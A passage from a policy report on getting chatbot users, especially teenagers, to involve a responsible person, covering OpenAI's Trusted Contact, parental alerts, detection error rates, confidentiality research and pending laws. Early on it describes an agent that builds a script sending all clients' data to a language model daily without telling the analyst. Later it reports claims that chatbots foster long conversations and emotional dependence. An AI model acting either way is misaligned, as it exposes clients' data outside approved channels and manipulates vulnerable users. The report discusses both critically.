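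If she doesn't know the rules, she could start by looking up the company's policy or asking her manager whether staff may use chatbots for client work. That is easier than confessing. It doesn't tell the manager about this memo, but it might lead to a conversation in which she can mention it.

An AI system can also put the disclosure in the work it produces. If the outline in *Lacey v. State Farm* had started with a note that AI had written it and nobody had checked the citations, the note would have warned the second firm, unless the lawyer who sent the outline had deleted that note.

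This matters even more with agents, because users may not know what an agent has built. When the analyst's agent wrote a script to process loan applications, it should have told her that the script would send every client's data to a language model each morning, and suggested that she ask the IT department first.

Such reminders will probably work best with people who have never thought to mention their AI use. People who hide it because they fear their manager's disapproval will still have that fear after a reminder.

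### Would users ignore the prompts or go elsewhere?

People may stop reading a suggestion that they see too often. If the system answers every sad message with "consider talking to a trusted adult", the girl may learn to skip the last line of each reply, even when it matters most. A question about her own situation is harder to skip than a stock sentence, and a draft message gives her a way to act on the advice. These are good reasons for the system to ask rarely and specifically, but none of the tests with simulated teenagers compared different ways of asking or measured how quickly real users start ignoring repeated suggestions.

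Some users might also leave for a chatbot that doesn't ask them to involve a responsible person. In *I am here for you* (2025), adolescents read two chatbot conversations, one in a "relational" style and one in a "transparent" style, and said which chatbot they would prefer to use. The relational style appealed especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. If repeated requests drove such a teenager from a general assistant to a companion app, she would probably be worse off, since the companion chatbots in Brewster and colleagues' test referred teenagers to help in only 11% of conversations.

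But the adolescents only read the conversations, and they weren't choosing between a chatbot that suggests telling an adult and one that doesn't. A warm chatbot can still ask the girl whether she has spoken to her dad.

Providers may have another reason to worry about losing users. Advocates quoted by Knutsson argue that chatbots often encourage long conversations, and a company that benefits from these has little commercial reason to send a teenager to talk to her father. OpenAI's rules, however, emphasize offline relationships and ban encouraging emotional dependence. Outsiders could judge how well ChatGPT follows these rules if OpenAI published how often ChatGPT suggests telling someone and how often teenagers stop using it afterwards.

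## When should a company alert a responsible person itself?

A provider has the strongest case for alerting someone when a user's life may be at risk, a trained person has reviewed the conversation, and the user knew beforehand that an alert was possible. OpenAI and Meta now send alerts on roughly these terms. But the alerts go only to people a user or family has signed up in advance, so the father of the 14-year-old would not get one. Lawmakers disagree about whether companies should address this by telling parents about a child's chatbot account from the start.

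### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact in May 2026 for adults who want someone to hear about it if they are in danger. The announcement from OpenAI and a help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe six steps:

1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings and gives that person's email address, and preferably a phone number too.
2. The person receives an invitation that explains the role and has a week to accept it. If they decline or don't reply, the user can choose someone else.
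3. Automated monitoring looks for signs that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that raises a serious safety concern.
4. If the system flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact.
5. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the conversation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers think the situation may be serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. It says that suicide came up in a potentially concerning way and asks the contact to check in, but it includes no details or transcripts.

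The fourth step means that OpenAI doesn't send a conversation to a reviewer or alert the contact without first notifying the user. The drawback is that some users will learn that an alert may be coming and then have to wait to find out whether the reviewers send it. A user who regrets naming someone could presumably remove the contact while waiting, since the settings allow this at any point.

The contact is often a friend rather than a responsible person. The feature can't reveal hidden use, because the contact learns from the invitation that the user has a ChatGPT account. It works for people who have already decided to involve someone else.

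### Alerts to parents from OpenAI and Meta

ChatGPT has alerts for linked accounts. Parents who use Instagram's supervision tools can also get alerts about Meta's assistant, Meta AI, according to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026).

| | Trusted Contact | Linked teenage account on ChatGPT | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enrols | An adult user names another adult, who must accept | A parent and a teenager both agree | A parent who uses Instagram supervision |
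| What triggers an alert | Possible risk of suicide | Serious self-harm concerns, signs of disordered eating, or a ban for violent activity | Signs of possible suicide or self-harm, even if ambiguous |
| What the recipient learns | That suicide came up in a concerning way | The type of concern | That the teenager may be at risk, with advice on how to raise it |
| Who can stop the alerts | The user or the contact | The parent can opt out, and either of them can unlink | Meta's announcement mentions no opt-out |

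ChatGPT's alerts about violence began in July 2026. They aren't meant to cover fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger, according to OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish version of its page on parental controls.

OpenAI and Meta would both rather send a wrong alert than miss a real danger. OpenAI admits that it may raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. Meta will alert the parent if it can't tell what a teenager meant, although a person first reviews every chat its system flags. Meta's alerts began in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and the company plans to offer them worldwide by the end of 2026.

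Meta has also planned a feature for parents who know about the chatbot but not what their teenagers use it for. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, Mosseri and Wang (2025) promised supervising parents information about the topics their teenagers discuss with AI. A father who thought of the chatbot as a French tutor might reconsider if he saw "friendship" and "food" among the topics, and he could ask about either without reading the conversation.

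### Users who have enrolled nobody

These systems can't alert anyone whose contact details the provider doesn't have, so they couldn't reach the parents of 920 of the 1,000 teenagers in the earlier example. Instagram's alerts about repeated searches for suicide terms have the same limit, since they go only to parents enrolled in supervision (Ortutay, 2026).

A company can alert the emergency services without their having to enrol first. Meta made more than 19,000 referrals to them in a year over Facebook and Instagram posts that suggested a risk of suicide, and it is building a way to do the same for conversations that adults and teenagers have with Meta AI. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was working out when to contact the police or other emergency services, for example if a teenager's life was in immediate danger and it couldn't reach a parent.

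Calling emergency services helps only in the most extreme cases. If a girl has skipped lunch for three weeks, her father needs to know, but a police officer at the door at one in the morning could frighten her badly and stop her from mentioning food to a chatbot again. Her problem is too serious to ignore but not urgent enough for an ambulance, and nobody has signed up to receive alerts about her.

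The lending manager won't get an alert either. Trusted Contact isn't available in the versions of ChatGPT that companies buy for their staff, and it covers suicide, not client files. A provider usually doesn't know who a user's manager is. Even if it did, reading customers' conversations to report them to their employers would be hard to justify when the danger is a badly checked memo. Approved tools and disclosure are better remedies at work.

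### Why most automated flags are wrong

Very few chatbot users show signs of planning suicide, so even an accurate detector will mostly flag people who are not at risk. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

Suppose that a detector catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99.5% of everyone else (its specificity). These two rates are invented, and they are generous. The detector finds 1,350 of the 1,500 people at risk. It also flags 0.5% of the other 998,500, which is about 4,990 people:

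*share of flags that are right = 1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 4,990) = 0.21*

So only about one flag in five is right, which is why both companies put a person between the detector and the parent. If reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and reject 90% of the wrong ones, the numbers look much better:

| | People at risk | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| In a million users | 1,500 | 998,500 |
| The detector flags | 1,350 | about 4,990 |
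| The reviewers confirm | 1,215 | about 500 |

About 71% of the alerts are now right, but another 135 people are missed, in addition to the 150 the detector missed. A million enrolled users would produce about 6,340 flags a week for reviewers to read, or 38 an hour around the clock, so keeping the promise of a review within an hour depends on how many reviewers OpenAI employs.

A teenager who is never at risk has a 0.5% chance of being wrongly flagged each week. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag over a year is about 23%, which review reduces to about 2.6%. In practice, the same people are probably wrongly flagged repeatedly, such as a teenager who writes gloomy short stories.

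How many wrong alerts are acceptable depends on how much harm they do compared with a missed danger. A company that wants to do the least harm should send an alert when:

*chance that the danger is real > harm of a wrong alert ÷ (harm of a wrong alert + harm of a missed danger)*

If missing a teenager in danger is ten times as bad as frightening a family for nothing, the company should alert a parent whenever the chance of danger is above one in eleven. By that standard, even unreviewed flags, which have a one in five chance of being right, would justify an alert, and Meta's policy of alerting parents in ambiguous cases is sensible. But the calculation leaves out the effect on other teenagers. Some may stop telling chatbots anything that could trigger an alert if they hear about a classmate who lost her phone after a wrong one.

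### Does the prospect of an alert keep teenagers quiet?

The best evidence comes from doctors, who have dealt with this problem for decades. In *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care*, Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned 562 students at three Californian high schools to hear one of three recordings of a visit to the doctor. Depending on the recording, the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it.

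Of the students who heard either promise, 46.5% said they were willing to disclose sensitive information about sex, drugs or their mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard no promise. The promises also raised the share who would seek care in future from 53% to 67%. The share willing to return was 72% among students promised complete confidentiality and 62% among those promised confidentiality with exceptions.

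*Effect of Mandatory Parental Notification on Adolescent Girls' Use of Sexual Health Care Services* (Reddy, Fleming and Swain, 2002) reports a survey of 950 girls under 18 at Planned Parenthood clinics in Wisconsin. Fifty-nine percent said that if the clinic had to tell their parents they wanted prescription contraceptives, they would stop using some or all of its sexual health services, or delay testing or treatment for sexually transmitted infections.

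A later review of confidentiality in treating young people with mental disorders, *A Matter of Trust*, reaches a similar conclusion. Adolescents who fear that a doctor will tell their parents are more reluctant to seek care, and some go without it. Even a brief conversation about confidentiality seems to make them more willing to talk, but many don't know what a doctor may pass on. In one study it cites, most adolescents had never discussed confidentiality with their mental health provider.

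These findings apply only loosely to chatbots. The persuasion experiments and patient surveys measured what teenagers said they would do, and the students in Ford and colleagues' study were judging a doctor on a tape. The Wisconsin girls were thinking about contraception, which a parent might forbid, whereas a safety alert concerns a danger that the teenager may half want someone to notice. Teenagers may also forget that alerts exist, especially after months without one. On the other hand, a girl can switch to a different chatbot in seconds, while she may have no other doctor to see if she doesn't trust hers.

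Still, the two studies give a rough range for the cost. The fall from 46.5% to 39% means that 16% of the students who would have talked to a doctor who promised confidentiality kept quiet without the promise. The Wisconsin figure of 59% is a pessimistic upper estimate. Take 100 teenagers in danger who have linked accounts and would confide in a chatbot if it never told anyone, and suppose, as in the earlier example, that 80% of parents respond well to an alert:

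| | 16 teenagers stop confiding | 59 teenagers stop confiding |
|---|---|---|
| The system detects 70% of the dangers | 47 get useful help | 23 get useful help |
| The system detects 10% of the dangers | 7 get useful help | 3 get useful help |

Alerts look worthwhile when detection is good, even if they deter many teenagers from confiding in the chatbot. But when detection is poor, 59 teenagers might keep quiet so that three can get help, and the 59 would also lose any help the chatbot could have given, such as suggesting they call a crisis line or talk to an aunt. ChatGPT's alerts could do more harm than good if they are as unreliable as the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests suggested, because even alerts that rarely work can discourage teenagers from speaking up.

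The medical studies also support telling teenagers about alerts in advance. A chatbot that sends safety alerts resembles the doctor who promised confidentiality with exceptions. Students who heard about the exceptions were no less willing to return than those who heard nothing (62% against 53%, a difference that could be due to chance). Explaining the limits may therefore put few teenagers off, while a teenager who learns of them from an angry parent could lose trust altogether. Younger teenagers may be especially surprised, since *Understanding of and Barriers to Electronic Health Record Patient Portal Access* found that patients aged 13 to 15 were more confident than older patients that what they told their doctor would stay private.

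### Should parents find out by default?

If the main problem is that parents haven't enrolled, one answer is a law that doesn't depend on voluntary enrollment. It could require a custodial account, which a parent sets up and controls for a child, or a parent's consent when a teenager creates an account or downloads the app. Or it could require providers to alert a parent in a crisis, whether or not the family has signed up for alerts.

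The most ambitious proposal in the United States is the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), which senators from both parties introduced in April. It would allow children under 13 to use a chatbot only through a "family account". When a user aged 13 to 17 tried to open an account, the provider would have to notify a parent directly, get the parent's verifiable consent, and offer a family account as an option. The provider would also have to close a teenager's existing account if no parent had consented.

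The notice would inform the father of the chatbot on the day his daughter signed up, which no existing alert does. The bill's supporters include the American Federation of Teachers and the American Counseling Association. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* presents the bill as putting parents in charge instead of technology companies.

It would still leave several ways for a minor's use to stay hidden. The duties apply only if the provider knows, or the circumstances clearly imply, that the user is a minor. They also apply only to people who register an account or create a profile, so they could miss a girl who uses a chatbot without signing in. They cover services whose primary function is to provide a chatbot, which may exclude a search engine with a chatbot inside it, like the one in the North Carolina lawsuit. Similarly, a rule that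 applied when someone downloads an app would miss chatbots used in a web browser. A father who consented to a homework tool in September could still be unaware in March of what his daughter was telling it.

The family account would go much further than a notice, giving the parent "a full record of the conversations and activity". Mullin (2026) objects to this in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. EFF warns that a central archive of what teenagers have told chatbots would attract hackers and people suing the family, and that one parent might use it against the other in a dispute. It also points out that a 17-year-old doesn't need a parent's permission to borrow a library book or use a search engine.

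The bill says it doesn't require providers to verify ages, but EFF expects companies to check them anyway to avoid liability, which would mean collecting more information about everyone. The Reason Foundation's *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* raises similar privacy concerns and adds that the consent rules may conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) argues for better parental controls and safeguards against documented harms instead of age verification and bans.

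Abuse at home is the hardest objection to answer. The 15-year-old whose stepfather hits him might need permission from that household to use a chatbot, and a parent with a family account could read what he wrote about the abuse. The bill as introduced makes no exception for a child in his position in its rules on consent and family accounts. A parent who disapproves of a teenager's sexuality or religious doubts could also do harm with such a record.

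People in this dispute often confuse three parental powers that a law could separate: learning that an account exists, forbidding it, and reading the conversations. Only the first is necessary to end hidden use. Letting a parent forbid the account is reasonable for a ten-year-old but much harder to justify for a 17-year-old. Giving parents full transcripts is hard to defend for most teenagers, because it exposes every conversation when a safety alert can warn parents about the few sentences that matter. Even telling a parent that the account exists could be dangerous in an abusive home, where a violent stepfather may demand the password.

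OpenAI currently lets an adult choose a friend or an aunt as a Trusted Contact, but someone under 18 can link only to a parent or guardian. The boy can't name his aunt unless she is his guardian, although he has far more need than most adults to choose who is alerted.

### What American law requires

The CHATBOT Act has unanimous support from the Senate Commerce Committee but still has to pass the full Senate and the House. If it doesn't, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

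Other federal bills are in the same position. The House passed its own package of children's online safety measures on 29 June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). On 5 August a Senate committee approved four competing bills, some about chatbots, and several senators had called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). One of the four was the Kids Online Safety Act, and Hagen (2026) notes in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* that the two chambers still have to settle their differences.

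States have moved faster. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. California's Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, is the most relevant to alerts. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. It covers "companion chatbots", but Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the definition to include some general-purpose chatbots, because it depends on what a chatbot can do, not how the company sells it.

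Under the text of the law copied in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a provider that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can comply without alerting a parent. It must do at least one of two things. It can notify the parent, if the accounts are linked and the message wouldn't put the child at risk of serious harm, and it must then tell the child as well. Or it can connect the child directly to a crisis line. This is weaker than the description in *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, which lists notice to a parent among the law's requirements in such cases. An earlier version, described in a California Legislature analysis, included notice to a linked parent within 12 hours of signs of a substantial risk.

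Two less prominent rules in the law may do more to help unaware parents find out. From July 2027, a child's account will by default have no push notifications, a limit of one hour per session and two hours a day, and restrictions on what the chatbot remembers from earlier conversations. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, so a teenager who wants a third hour has a reason to send the invitation. Few other measures make teenagers want to end hidden use, though this one wouldn't affect the 14-year-old if her late-night conversations are short.

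The other rule requires a provider to notify a parent, "if practicable", when it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot. This duty isn't limited to linked accounts, so the law may sometimes require a company to find a parent who never enrolled, but only after the child has been harmed.

The exception for children at risk from a parent is valuable, but the provider can apply it only if it knows about the danger. A boy whose stepfather hits him might tell the chatbot only that he wants to die. The reviewers would then not know about the abuse, and an alert could go to the stepfather.

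New York has focused on the chatbots themselves. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that a law Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October 2026 bans 12 categories of unsafe features for minors, such as encouraging self-harm or pretending to be human, and requires providers to check users' ages. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like refusals and age prediction, these protections apply whether or not a parent knows about the chatbot.

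### China's emergency contacts

Since 15 July 2026, China has required providers of AI companion services to intervene if they detect a threat to a user's life, including an intention to commit suicide, and to promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). American lawmakers have so far avoided requiring this. Under the Chinese rules, users must supply that contact when they sign up, along with other necessary information such as their age. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent, and parents of minors can receive safety alerts and see summaries of use.

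In principle, this solves the problem of users who have enrolled nobody. In the earlier example, alerts brought useful help to 45 of 1,000 teenagers in danger. If every account had a real parent's details, the same detector and parents would bring it to 560. Some teenagers would give false details and others would stop confiding, but even if half did the first and 59% of the rest did the second, about 115 would still get help. Under the same assumptions, with the weaker detection rate of 10%, about 16 would get help with the rule and 6 without it.

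The number of wrong alerts would also grow. If the reviewers were as accurate as in the example above, the company would send about 500 wrong alerts a week for every million users with a contact, and some would reach homes where a child isn't safe.

China's rules also have limited scope. They apply to services that offer continuing emotional interaction and exclude general question-answering, work assistants and educational tools, so a girl who confided in her homework chatbot might not be covered. The largest fine, for violations that endanger life and cause harm, is about $30,000. A draft went further, requiring a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm. The scholar Jeremy Daum warned that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

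An American or European provider could adopt only the emergency contact. At sign-up, it could ask every teenager to name a trusted adult, who would receive an invitation and an explanation of when an alert might come. The boy could choose his aunt. The 14-year-old might choose the school nurse. Her father still wouldn't know about the chatbot, but an adult could step in if the conversations about lunch became dangerous. Some teenagers would skip the question or name a friend's older brother. The provider would then have to decide whether to let them continue without a suitable contact or turn them away, which would send them to a competitor that doesn't ask for one.
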